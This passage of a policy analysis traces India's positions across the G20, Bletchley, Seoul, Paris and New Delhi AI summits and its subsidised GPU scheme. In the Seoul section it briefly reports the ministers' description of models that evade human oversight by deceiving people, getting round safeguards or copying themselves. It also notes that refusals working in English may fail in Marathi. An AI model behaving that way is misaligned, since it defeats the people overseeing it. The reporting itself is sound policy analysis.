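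The Bletchley Declaration left India free to set its own domestic AI policy, since the governments planned to build "risk-based policies" and accepted that these might differ with national circumstances. The text repeats the list of concerns from the G20's New Delhi declaration nearly word for word. It also reuses the phrase "pro-innovation", but with a weaker commitment. G20 leaders had said they would pursue such an approach, while the governments at Bletchley only recognised that countries should consider its importance. India can cite the overlap as a sign of its influence, but Britain and most of the other large delegations had also agreed to the G20 paragraph, and any of them could have suggested reusing it.

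Chandrasekhar's speech supported regulation more than the phrase "pro-innovation" suggests. ThePrint's *India looks at AI with prism of openness, safety, trust and accountability* (2023) quotes him as warning that governments had allowed "innovation to get ahead of regulation" on social media, which had led to toxicity, misinformation and weaponisation. He said he did not understand expressions like "AI for good", although the G20 paragraph that India had just steered through used a similar expression in its heading. He also said that Modi wanted a coalition of nations to shape the future of technology, "rather than one country or two countries". This argument is about who decides, so it would apply to a cap on frontier AI agreed between Washington and Beijing, whatever the cap's merits.

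The comparison with social media suggests that Chandrasekhar was thinking mainly of harm to users. According to IndiaAI (2023), a government portal, he also took part in a discussion of frontier risks on the second day. But the portal's summary of the declaration for Indian readers leaves out catastrophic harm, though it mentions aligning AI with human intentions and exploring AI's full potential.

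### Two texts in Seoul

The AI Seoul Summit of May 2024 issued two main texts. India did not join the leaders' declaration, but its ministers accepted the second text the following day. Singh and colleagues list India as a notable omission from Seoul, which is correct only for the leaders' declaration.

On 21 May the leaders of the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union adopted the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). They supported creating or expanding AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. In an annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the same group backed closer coordination of that work. India is not listed in either document. Indonesia, Kenya, the United Arab Emirates and most of the other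 countries that sent ministers the next day are also missing, so India is most likely absent because few countries were invited, not because it refused to join.

On 22 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, ministers from 27 countries, including India and the United States, and a representative of the European Union issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity*, which addresses severe risks from frontier AI. The UK government's press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* confirms the list of countries. China took part in the discussions but is not on the list.

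The ministers described dangerous models more precisely than the Bletchley governments had. They said a model would pose a severe risk if it could meaningfully help terrorists or other non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons. They said the same of a model that could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, getting round safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without permission. India signed the statement, including its description of this second danger, the one sceptics most often dismiss as speculative.

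The statement's main new idea is a threshold, the level at which a model's risks would be severe "without appropriate mitigations". Suppose the dangerous capability were guiding an untrained person through making a pathogen. Evaluators would first test whether a model could do it. If it could, they would check its safeguards, such as whether it refuses such requests and how easily a determined user can get past the refusal. A model might therefore cross the threshold in raw ability and still go on sale because its safeguards were good enough. The ministers did not specify what should happen if the safeguards were inadequate.

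They did not set any thresholds either. They wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academics to identify them, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. The British press release made this sound firmer by calling it an agreement to develop shared thresholds. In the same release, Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, said that companies would set levels of risk beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would work out where risks become severe. Only the companies' part would restrain anyone, and it belonged to a separate set of voluntary commitments that 16 companies had made the day before. *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, published by the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA, points out that nobody can punish a company for breaking those commitments.

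One sentence in the ministers' statement bears directly on India. In it, the ministers recognised their role in establishing frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models that are "commercially or publicly available" in their jurisdictions. A promise limited to models built at home would have little effect on India, which has no frontier developer, but India is one of the largest markets for ChatGPT. If India meant what it accepted in Seoul, it cannot leave frontier risk entirely to the countries where the companies are based.

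The ministers used stronger language on access than on thresholds, where they expressed a plan and an ambition. They were "committed" to making AI resources easier to obtain for start-ups, small firms and universities, while respecting intellectual property, and to education and training that would help narrow the AI divide between countries. But neither part of the statement has a budget or an enforceable deadline, and "AI-related resources" could mean anything from a training course to a cluster of GPUs.

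In Seoul, India also backed the main international assessment of AI safety science. The British government told the UK Parliament that it had announced a "State of the Science" report at Bletchley, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. This became the International AI Safety Report. The Seoul ministers noted the interim edition, looked forward to the final one and resolved to work together on future reports about AI risk. Noting a report does not mean agreeing with it, so India did not endorse any particular finding. Its support still has some value because the report gives governments an assessment that does not come from the companies selling the models.

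### Co-chairing in Paris

France organised the AI Action Summit of 10 and 11 February 2025, and President Emmanuel Macron invited Modi to co-chair it. Macron also asked Modi to give the opening address at the plenary, according to the Embassy of India in Paris' *Prime Minister co-chairs AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). This ceremonial duty was the most visible part of Modi's role.

Abhishek Singh of MeitY and Henri Verdier of the French foreign ministry led a group on AI governance that met for seven months and brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. According to their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, members mapped the subjects that governance should cover, from safety and military use to language and market structure, and looked for gaps and overlaps. They made it clear from the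 outset that governance need not mean regulation and could consist of codes of conduct, voluntary commitments or open standards. Their talks on making countries' standards compatible were inconclusive. The group also compiled a review of existing initiatives but did not publish it because the rapporteurs could not check what each organisation had reported about itself.

The two co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, then added their own conclusion that the world needs to design a system of AI governance, while admitting that the group had not properly debated the question. Chairs have some room to shape the summary of the meetings they run. Singh and Verdier also warned of a race that neglects safety, but they did not propose a limit on frontier models or report that the group had discussed one.

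India's influence on the summit's closing statement is harder to judge. Vaishnaw claimed in a LinkedIn post that India had "played a pivotal role", as Daily Excelsior's *India played pivotal role in shaping Paris AI summit leaders’ statement* reported. The themes fit India's priorities, but a member of the summit's steering committee, writing in Partnership on AI's *AI Action Summit*, attributes the move away from safety to the French government, which wanted to promote open innovation, sustainability and inclusion. The text was also ready before the leaders arrived. The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that it was circulating on 7 February, four days before Modi spoke. Any Indian influence on the wording must have come mostly from officials in the preceding months.

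Modi's speech, published by India's Prime Minister's Office, is a better guide to what India wanted. He called for collective global efforts to set standards and address risks, and said that governance is "not just about managing risks and rivalries". He said it should also promote innovation and ensure access for all, especially in the Global South, which most lacks computing power, talent, data and money. He asked for open-source systems and unbiased datasets. The risks he discussed were bias, cyberattacks, disinformation, deepfakes, lost jobs and energy use.

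Modi mentioned superhuman AI only at the end of his speech. He said that some people worry about machines surpassing human intelligence, but that only humans hold the key to their future, and a sense of responsibility must guide them. He didn't dismiss the worry, but he proposed nothing to address it. He also didn't describe safety rules as a way of holding back India's development, though giving the opening speech at a world summit gave him an easy opportunity to do so.

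### How the Paris statement changed the subject

India and France jointly said that the Paris summit was meant to build on the "important milestones" of Bletchley and Seoul, according to a statement on Modi's visit from India's Prime Minister's Office (2025). The closing statement of the AI Action Summit (2025) commends both meetings and notes the voluntary commitments that companies had made. But it does not mention catastrophic harm, loss of control, biological weapons or frontier models, and it contains none of the thresholds that the Seoul ministers had hoped to have proposals for by then. On risk, the signatories promised to keep addressing threats to information integrity and to continue working on transparency.

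The signatories offered much more on other subjects. Their first priority was to make AI accessible to reduce digital divides. They also wanted to avoid market concentration, protect workers and make AI environmentally sustainable. The founding members of a new platform for public-interest AI would support projects on data, computing, talent and finance. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. Krishnan of MeitY said afterwards that the emphasis had been on "innovation-driven AI", according to LatestLY's *India keen on innovation-driven AI, its responsible use* (2025).

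Singh and colleagues count 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley Declaration, 14 in the Seoul leaders' declaration and six in the Paris statement. The count is crude, because the six Paris references include the word "safe" in lists of adjectives and the name of the Bletchley summit. Descriptions of how a model might become dangerous disappeared between Seoul and Paris.

The Permanent Mission of India to the UN called the Paris summit "a decisive point" at which governments began to ask how to put principles into practice. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, accused the summit of boosterism. India's description is fair for access and energy, where Paris created new bodies, but not for severe risks, where the practical step would have been to finish the work on thresholds.

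Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed the Paris statement, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission, but the United States and Britain did not. According to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*, a British spokesperson said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not go far enough on the harder questions of national security. CSIS adds that the Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and inclusivity. MP-IDSA notes that the United States gave no official reason, and suggests that Britain may also have wanted to avoid antagonising it. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry", as the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported. The United States withheld its support even though the statement contained no limits and left out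 frontier risk.

### What India's name on these texts is worth

The five texts differ most in the risks they name and hardly at all in what they require.

| Text | Risk named | Limit named | Access named | Duty created |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G20, September 2023 | General concerns such as bias, privacy and safety | None | Equitable sharing of benefits | None in law; promise of further discussions |
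| Bletchley, November 2023 | Catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control | None | Help with capacity-building welcomed | None in law; promise to cooperate on research and policy |
| GPAI, December 2023 | Misinformation, unemployment, threats to rights | None | Computing, data and software for researchers | None in law; support for projects |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Chemical and biological weapons; evasion of human oversight | None; plan to identify severe-risk thresholds | Resources for start-ups and universities; training | None in law; ambition to develop proposals |
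| Paris, February 2025 | Threats to information integrity; effects on jobs and energy | None | Smaller digital divides; public-interest AI platform | None in law; promise to continue work on transparency |

These texts are not treaties and provide for no inspections, so India risked little by agreeing to them. But it stayed out of the non-binding documents on military AI in The Hague and Seoul, and it has voted against single paragraphs of a UN resolution because it disliked their wording. Its officials evidently read such texts closely, so their acceptance of the Bletchley and Seoul language is fair evidence that in 2023 and 2024 India did not see talk of catastrophic risk, or of severe-risk thresholds, as a pretext for containment.

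What India accepted at Bletchley and Seoul is much weaker evidence that it would accept an actual limit. Nobody there asked it to agree that companies must halt above a certain capability, or to open an Indian data centre to inspectors. India's record under the Chemical Weapons Convention is a better test of whether it would accept such measures.

The lists of signatories are also weak evidence that India acted as a bridge. India is one of 20 countries, including Chile, Kenya and Switzerland, that appear on the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris lists, counting New zealand, which joined the Bletchley Declaration late. All 20 joined the Seoul statement with the United States and without China, and the Paris statement with China and without the United States. Unlike nearly all the others, India co-chaired the Paris summit. Nine months earlier, ministers had said they hoped to have proposals on thresholds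 ready for that summit, but Modi did not mention them when he opened the plenary.

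## How India used the New Delhi summit

India was the only host of the AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. At the Paris summit, it had shared the chair with France, which had set much of the agenda. This time India chose the title, set up the working groups, sent the invitations and proposed the closing text. Only the text needed other governments' consent, so the summit is better evidence of India's priorities than any declaration it had joined elsewhere.

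### The title, the working groups and the guests

India arranged the programme under three "sutras", or themes (people, planet and progress), and seven "chakras", each with a working group. The groups covered human capital, inclusion, safe and trusted AI, resilience and efficiency, economic growth and social good, science, and access to AI resources. According to Singh and colleagues at the think tank Carnegie India, the organisers wanted governments to talk less about who builds the most capable model and more about how to use such models.

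The working groups probably shaped the outcome more than the summit's title did. Each got its own section in the declaration and at least one voluntary initiative, so any subject with a group was sure to appear. Reskilling and energy efficiency had groups, while frontier risk, the main subject at Bletchley, was at most part of the work of the group on safe and trusted AI, which also covered transparency, reliability and public trust.

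Preparations began with a public consultation in June 2025. On 11 December, the group on safe and trusted AI held a conclave at IIT Madras, an engineering institute in Chennai. According to CeRAI's announcement, *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025), participants would discuss how to apply safety principles in ways that suit local conditions. The Observer Research Foundation, a New Delhi think tank, also held events abroad, and *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Yadav, Heyes and Sarma, 2026) collects the lessons. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reports that the opening remarks at a dialogue in New Delhi presented India as a bridge between advanced economies and poorer ones. India could fill that role by helping poorer countries obtain and use AI, without brokering any limit on what the leading companies build.

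India opened the summit to the public, unlike the closed meeting at Bletchley. Attendance estimates range from 300,000, in Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), to 600,000, from Singh and colleagues. Krishnan said MeitY wanted to give more people access to leading thinkers in AI. The official guests included more than 20 heads of state or government and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Modi chaired a round table for company heads. CPPR, a think tank in Kochi, reports a complaint that labour leaders, human rights defenders and others in civil society had no equivalent.

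Much of the event was a trade fair, with more than 300 exhibitors. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, thought it was as much an advertisement for India's AI industry as a diplomatic meeting, and the Brookings participants called it "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". The organisers expelled an Indian university that had passed off a Chinese robot dog as its own invention.

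The fair drew promises of money. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years. The Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani pledged $210 billion between them, but Reliance will spend its share over seven years and Adani by 2035. *The Big Picture* (2026), a summary by the consultancy The Asia Group, describes Microsoft's $50 billion for the Global South and Google's $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam as existing plans that the companies repeated in New Delhi. Still, India was seeking so much investment from AI companies that it had a good reason not to propose limits on them that week.

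### What the declaration contains

The official text of the summit declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), is short. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a copy circulated in Brussels on 10 February, is almost identical but has letters in place of country names. Negotiators had therefore settled the wording at least nine days before the leaders met, so discussions at the summit could have changed little of it.

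Each of the seven sections makes a general statement about AI and then mentions one or more initiatives.

| Section | Voluntary initiative | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Promote access to basic AI resources and support local innovation |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons | Help countries copy AI projects that have worked elsewhere |
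| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons and a guidance note | Pool testing tools, benchmarks and good practice |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Connect researchers and pool their AI capabilities |
| Access for social empowerment | Platform for exchanging knowledge | Spread practices that help more people use AI |
| Human capital | Reskilling principles and a workforce playbook | Prepare workers for an economy that uses AI |
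| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Guiding principles and an infrastructure playbook | Develop resilient systems that use less energy |

The governments do not promise to take part in any of these initiatives. They "take note of" most of them and "recognize" the rest. In diplomatic drafting, taking note of a document means acknowledging that it exists, without approving it. Countries that wanted to join an initiative had to endorse it separately, and far fewer did. CPPR counts 22 countries that endorsed the charter and 24 that endorsed the reskilling principles, about a quarter of the number that endorsed the declaration.

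The governments recognise the importance of "enhancing the affordability of and access to AI resources" that all countries need in order to develop and use AI, but they name no supplier, price or quantity. Nolan points out that they also avoid mentioning that a handful of companies and economies hold most of the computing power, data and expertise. The Paris signatories had wanted to prevent market concentration, and India's own AI Governance Guidelines have the same aim, but the text India proposed leaves it out. At the summit, UN secretary-general António Guterres called for a $3 billion global fund for AI, but the declaration's wording was already fixed and does not mention a fund.

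Sovereignty comes up once, in the preamble, where the governments undertake to build a shared understanding of AI "while respecting national sovereignty". The charter is also meant to respect national laws. These phrases reassure India that nobody will attach foreign conditions to its AI policy, and Washington that nobody is creating a world regulator. They could also hinder a future cap on training, which would probably require foreign inspectors in data centres, because a government that wanted to keep them out could quote the preamble.

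The section on secure and trusted AI has a sentence on protection against harm but does not identify the harm, which could be anything from stolen passwords to engineered viruses. The governments recognise the importance of "security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that enable innovation while promoting the public interest. They add that it remains important to understand "potential security aspects" better.

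The declaration sets no thresholds or limits for frontier models and does not call for testing before release. The words "risk", "safety" and "frontier" do not appear in it. It does not name the earlier summits, although the Paris signatories had commended Bletchley and Seoul. It also does not mention the second International AI Safety Report, which came out shortly before the summit and which its chair, Yoshua Bengio, presented in New Delhi. The report deals with dangerous-capability thresholds, which the Seoul ministers had left unfinished.

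The word "safety" seems to have dropped out during the preparations. India called its working group "Safe and Trusted AI", but the matching section of the declaration is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". Singh and colleagues report that the group proposed an "AI Safety Commons", which apparently became the Trusted AI Commons, and that India did not push to include safety in the declaration. The most likely reason is that India wanted the United States to sign. The United States had already removed "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute, and Britain had replaced it with "security" in the name of its own institute.

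### Two of the initiatives

The Trusted AI Commons is the initiative closest to safety work. CPPR describes it as an open collection of resources for testing AI: benchmarks, auditing tools, methods of reducing bias, and frameworks for red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its faults). India hosts a small secretariat, and a steering group meets twice a year. If Tanzania's government were buying a system to decide who gets welfare payments, for example, officials could adapt a test for unfairness from the collection instead of relying on the seller's word. By the end of February, 22 countries and UNICEF had endorsed the Commons, including Brazil, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Nigeria and Singapore, but not the United States.

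However, the Commons can only offer tools that someone has already built, and companies and a few well-funded state institutes hold most of the expertise in testing frontier models. Using the Commons and publishing the results are both voluntary.

The Global AI Impact Commons is a collection of success stories. Each entry uses a standard format to cover results, partners, and the money and skills needed, so that officials elsewhere can judge whether the project would work in their own country. Singh and colleagues, whose think tank helped to build the collection, give the example of Adalat AI, a tool used in Indian courtrooms. It is cheap to run and is being piloted in Africa, where several countries share India's common-law tradition. Singh and colleagues suggest adding failed projects too, since a government with a small budget needs to know what to avoid. The Impact Commons has no bearing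 on frontier limits.

### Ninety countries, including both AI powers

India published the declaration on 21 February, a day later than expected. It then had 88 endorsers (86 countries and two international organisations), according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Colombia joined later, and the foreign ministry's list now has 92 names: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

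Russia and Ukraine both endorsed the declaration, as did Iran and Israel. The Global South is less well represented. All 27 members of the European Union endorsed the declaration, but only 12 of Africa's 54 countries did, and Nigeria and South Africa are not among them. Pakistan is also missing. Some of these governments may not have sent anyone to the summit, so their absence does not necessarily mean that they objected.

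The signatures that mattered most to India were those of the United States and China. The two countries had not signed the same summit text since Bletchley, and the United States had refused to sign the most recent one, in Paris.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, led the American delegation. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," and complained of "risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity". The Paris summit had produced a "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable" AI, but the New Delhi Declaration does not contain the words "inclusive", "sustainable", "climate" or "equity". Its section corresponding to the working group on inclusion is about "access". The Americans reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism in Paris, whereas the New Delhi text has a "multistakeholder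 approach", which gives companies a place beside governments. Brookings concludes that Washington opposes new international bodies but may accept voluntary, non-binding cooperation.

The United States also used the summit to promote its AI exports. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists senior officials from the State and Commerce departments in the delegation. Kratsios announced loans and other finance to help developing countries buy American chips, cloud services and models, a scheme to include foreign companies' products in the exports, and technical volunteers from the Peace Corps. He defined "real AI sovereignty" as owning and using the best technology available rather than waiting to build everything at home. In practice, that technology is American, so the declaration's praise for "wide-scale adoption" of AI suits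 American export interests.

Kratsios also made the containment objection, more plainly than anything in the declaration, saying that a focus on safety and speculative risks "isolates developing countries from full participation in the AI economy" and protects established companies. Earlier in the speech, Kratsios reminded the audience that the previous administration's chip rule had put India "in a supposed second tier". The grievance about the chip rule is genuine, but a safety rule need not work the same way. If a regulator made a Californian company test a model for help with biological weapons before releasing it, a hospital in Bihar would at most get the model later. The point about established companies is stronger, because a large company can afford tests that would ruin a small one, but a rule could avoid this by applying only to the very largest training runs.

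Kratsios, the most prominent speaker to tell poorer countries that safety policy would hold them back, came from the United States, which has the most frontier AI companies. India gave him a platform but left his argument out of the text it proposed. The omission suggests that India was not trying to organise a coalition against restraint, since the United States was sympathetic and 90 countries were willing to sign something.

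Perrigo describes China as "all but absent" from the summit, which took place in the same week as Chinese New Year. India chose the dates, but there is no evidence that it meant to keep China away. China has not had to explain why it endorsed the declaration. It probably did so because it had accepted the texts at Bletchley and Paris, this one required less of it than either, and the references to sovereignty and access match its own diplomacy. On 20 February, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to reduce dependence on Chinese supply chains. China still endorsed the declaration the next day, which suggests that it probably does not attach much weight to it.

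Britain's endorsement is odder, because Britain had complained that the Paris statement did not go far enough on national security, which the New Delhi statement does not mention.

### Two pledges from thirteen companies

India obtained separate promises from the AI industry. On 19 February, Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, and company leaders joined Modi on stage, according to Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*. Thirteen developers signed. The Asia Group names eleven of them, none Chinese: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI from North America, and BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket from India.

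The companies first promised to publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their models, in time for the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. Governments could use it to study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. India has a particular interest in this because its software and outsourcing companies employ millions of people to do work that AI models increasingly do. Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer, told Perrigo at the summit that she was still waiting for a discussion of job losses. At present only the companies can see which tasks their customers give to a model. But they will also decide how to group the published data, and a broad category such as "business services" could hide much of that detail.

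The second promise was to test models better in languages and cultures that companies have neglected. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first commitment of its kind, though a non-binding one. At another session, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), Abhishek Singh of MeitY said that developers test most models mainly in English, while India has 22 official languages. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation said that in some local languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman whose waters have broken translates literally as "thrown away water". A model that takes the phrase literally may miss a medical emergency.

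Both promises are useful, but only the one on languages has much to do with frontier safety. A model's safeguards may work in English but fail in Marathi, so someone who wanted help with a weapon could ask in Marathi. Testing in more languages would find such gaps if companies tested refusals as well as ordinary answers. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* and the other accounts of the text do not mention a requirement to test refusals. Without one, a company could keep the promise by testing only ordinary answers, such as advice on growing rice.

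The New Delhi commitments were weaker on risk than those made in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to set levels of risk beyond which they would not release a model. No company in New Delhi promised to withhold a model, whatever its tests found. Perrigo notes that the commitments made no overt reference to the earlier summits' efforts to coordinate on risk. They do not cancel the Seoul promises, and companies may report on the new ones through the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary G7 scheme in which developers already describe how they manage risks. But India was offering these companies a huge market, and it asked for labour data and better language skills in return.

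Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the summit that the world might be "only a couple of years away from early forms of superintelligence". Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, thought that AI with general human abilities could arrive within five years. They spoke to a hall that was more than half empty because security staff had restricted entry at short notice. Mark Brakel, of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, told Nolan that people had discussed loss of control and national security "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but none of it reached the official outcome. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about loss of control, was more hopeful. He thought it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all, and wanted them to lead to binding agreements.

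### Safety in the side rooms

Frontier risk was discussed in New Delhi, mostly at events that India did not organise. AI Safety Connect, a group that meets alongside each AI summit, ran several days of panels, demonstrations and closed discussions. Its co-founder Cyrus Hodes told Asianet Newsable that "the word safety keeps missing from the title" and that he feared it was missing from the agenda too.

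The group's closing session, on 20 February, was a briefing for ministers on international coordination. AI Safety Connect's *International AI Safety Coordination* puts the room's capacity at 200, at a summit that hundreds of thousands attended. The transcript, in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), contains more about restraint than all the official documents. Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, said governments and companies should occasionally slow down or even pause to test and audit systems and share what they learn. He also wanted developers to report failures and near misses, and thought this reporting could grow into an international centre that passes alerts between laboratories and governments without punishing those who report in good faith.

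Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, spoke for countries that import AI and do not always set the rules. She compared AI to the Airbus A380, which is so large that the next aircraft has to wait longer before taking off. A transport minister cannot guess the safe distance, so engineers have to research and simulate it and check that it holds in a tropical thunderstorm. Airlines suffer if every airport picks a different figure. Teo concluded that AI needs better testing tools and compatible standards. Malaysia's minister, Gobind Singh Deo, described a safety network that South-East Asian governments had set up, and warned that standards without an agency to enforce them are only "strong on paper".

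Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute and an early investor in Anthropic, went much further. He wanted a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Asked how a ban could work, he said the cost of frontier AI makes it easier to govern, because a $10 billion project is very hard to carry out and impossible if it is illegal. He also argued that the rest of the world has more people and more economic power than the leading AI countries and could force a slowdown if it wanted to.

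Singapore and Malaysia each sent a minister to the event, held in India's own conference centre, but no Indian minister was on the panel. That absence alone proves little, since ministers hosting a summit have many other commitments. *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards*, a blog post by India's National e-Governance Division (NeGD), presents the session as a discussion of how developing economies can shape safety standards instead of remaining "rule-takers". The post, which carries a disclaimer that it may not reflect official policy, treats safety as another area in which poorer countries deserve a say, a view that is compatible with restraint but does not require it.

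The Indian government was more active in launching a research network that same afternoon. Canada's development research agency, IDRC, listed the government as a co-host of the event and called the network the Global South Network on AI Safety & Evaluation. It launched as the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, so this name, too, had lost the word "safety". Its founders include Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group, the responsible AI centre at IIT Madras and ITS Rio, a Brazilian institute. The Asia Group counts 15 institutions in all.

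The network announced five projects for its first year: tests of models in many languages, a classification of the ways AI harms women, guidance for governments buying AI, better evaluation methods, and a study of whether AI tools help doctors. None is about biological weapons or models that evade human control. The projects deal with failures that people in poorer countries are likely to face first and that laboratories in California may not notice. Chenai Chair, who directs an African language project, pointed out that a farming assistant with a male voice could increase violence against women in places with high gender inequality.

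Abhishek Singh said at the launch that the International AI Safety Report identifies the risks of frontier models, but that "just identifying the risk is not sufficient". Countries also need tools and benchmarks to deal with those risks, and Singh hoped the network would help check whether companies keep the promises they had made the day before. Outside checks are sensible because a company should not be the only judge of how well its models handle Hindi. The network also gives India evaluators who could later test for more dangerous capabilities.

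Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, called the network "timely but also late", and said Kenya was the only Global South country in the international group of AI safety institutes. If poorer countries cannot join the bodies that test frontier models, they have some reason to distrust the conclusions. Amir Banifatemi, of the technology company Cognizant, said companies leave safety out of their financial planning because "there is no penalty of not being safe", a problem that better tests will not solve.

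### Was breadth worth the price?

Critics commonly say that 90 countries could agree to the New Delhi Declaration only because it is so general. Daily Sabah reported that it included no concrete commitments, and Nolan found the practical details thin. CPPR, which admires the Trusted AI Commons, warns that a collection of tools will not protect anyone unless someone has to audit the systems in use. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, doubted that even a stronger text would matter. Leicht told Perrigo that frontier AI comes almost entirely from the United States, with a little from China, so nothing forces those two countries to coordinate with anyone else.

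Defenders of the summit reply that broad consent was the aim. The Asia Group argues that non-binding language made it easier for very different countries to take part. CPPR similarly argues that the separate initiatives let governments choose what suited them without agreeing on one binding text. Singh and colleagues say the result proves that a Global South country can set the terms of a major technology summit and win wide support for them. India also kept the United States in a process that it might have abandoned after Paris, which has some value for anyone who hopes a later summit will discuss limits.

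The United States and China both signed the Bletchley declaration even though it warned of AI's dangers. But the United States had a different government then, and the Trump administration seems very unlikely to have endorsed anything similar in New Delhi. If India had insisted on a paragraph about severe-risk thresholds, it would probably have lost the American signature and perhaps the summit's headline result.

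The need for consensus explains the declaration much better than it explains the opt-in documents. Twenty-two countries endorsed the Trusted AI Commons without the United States, including Britain, Canada, France, Japan and Singapore. Those five had joined India in Seoul in planning to identify thresholds for severe AI risks. India could have offered the same governments a voluntary paper continuing that unfinished work, and the United States could have stayed out, as it did with the Commons. None of the opt-in texts that CPPR lists is about thresholds, and there is no public sign that India proposed one.

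India had a reason to avoid annoying the United States during the week of the summit. It was joining Pax Silica and had just promised Indian researchers and start-ups thousands more GPUs, most of which would have to come from American companies.

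## Subsidised compute and what it makes India want from limits

The GPUs India promised at the summit will join a pool that the IndiaAI Mission has been assembling since 2024. Researchers, start-ups and public bodies rent processors from the pool at subsidised prices. The scheme puts the development claim into practice at home. It also gives the government, and the companies that supply or use the pool, reasons to prefer some limits on AI to others.

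### From tender to discount

The cabinet approved the mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of 10,371.92 crore (103.7 billion) rupees, about $1.25 billion at the time. Compute accounts for more than 40% of the total, according to an analysis by Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, cited in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026). The website veda.ng, which compared the mission's publicity with parliamentary papers, reports that safe and trusted AI gets about a fifth of the amount set aside for overheads. Overheads are 1% of the budget, so safety work receives about 0.2%.

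The mission mostly pays part of the rent on chips that private cloud companies own, rather than buying chips itself. In August 2024 it invited such companies to apply. The government later told the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament, that 19 had applied and ten had qualified. The ten, which included subsidiaries of the Reliance and Tata conglomerates, offered 18,693 GPUs, nearly twice the target of 10,000. Further rounds brought in more companies.

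The companies bid an hourly price for each type of chip. According to Communications Today, the lowest bidder for a type gets all the work until its chips are all in use, and the next lowest bidders then take turns. A company receives no work until it has obtained the chips and connected them to the mission's online portal.

The government told the Rajya Sabha that universities, researchers, start-ups, smaller businesses, governments and public agencies may apply for time on the chips. The mission can also approve other users. Most users pay 60% of the bid price and the government pays the rest. In May 2025 the lowest bid for an hour on one Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for training, was 153 rupees, according to the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). The 40% subsidy cuts that to 92 rupees, about a dollar, which is the H100 price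 Vaishnaw gave parliament that July, according to Morung Express' *IndiaAI Mission*.

Officials usually quote a lower figure, 65 rupees an hour. PIB's *Democratising AI in India* (2026), a paper from the government's press office, calls this nearly a third of the global average cost. But 65 rupees is an average across all the chips in the scheme, including much weaker ones, so a start-up that wants to train a large model pays more.

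Competition between the bidders accounts for more of the discount than the subsidy does. A PIB table for the first round lists a winning bid of 140 rupees for one version of the H100, compared with a market price of 456. The subsidy takes off another 56 rupees. Users get a very good deal, but companies that bid so low need to keep their chips busy.

### Thirty-eight thousand chips, about a fifth of them busy

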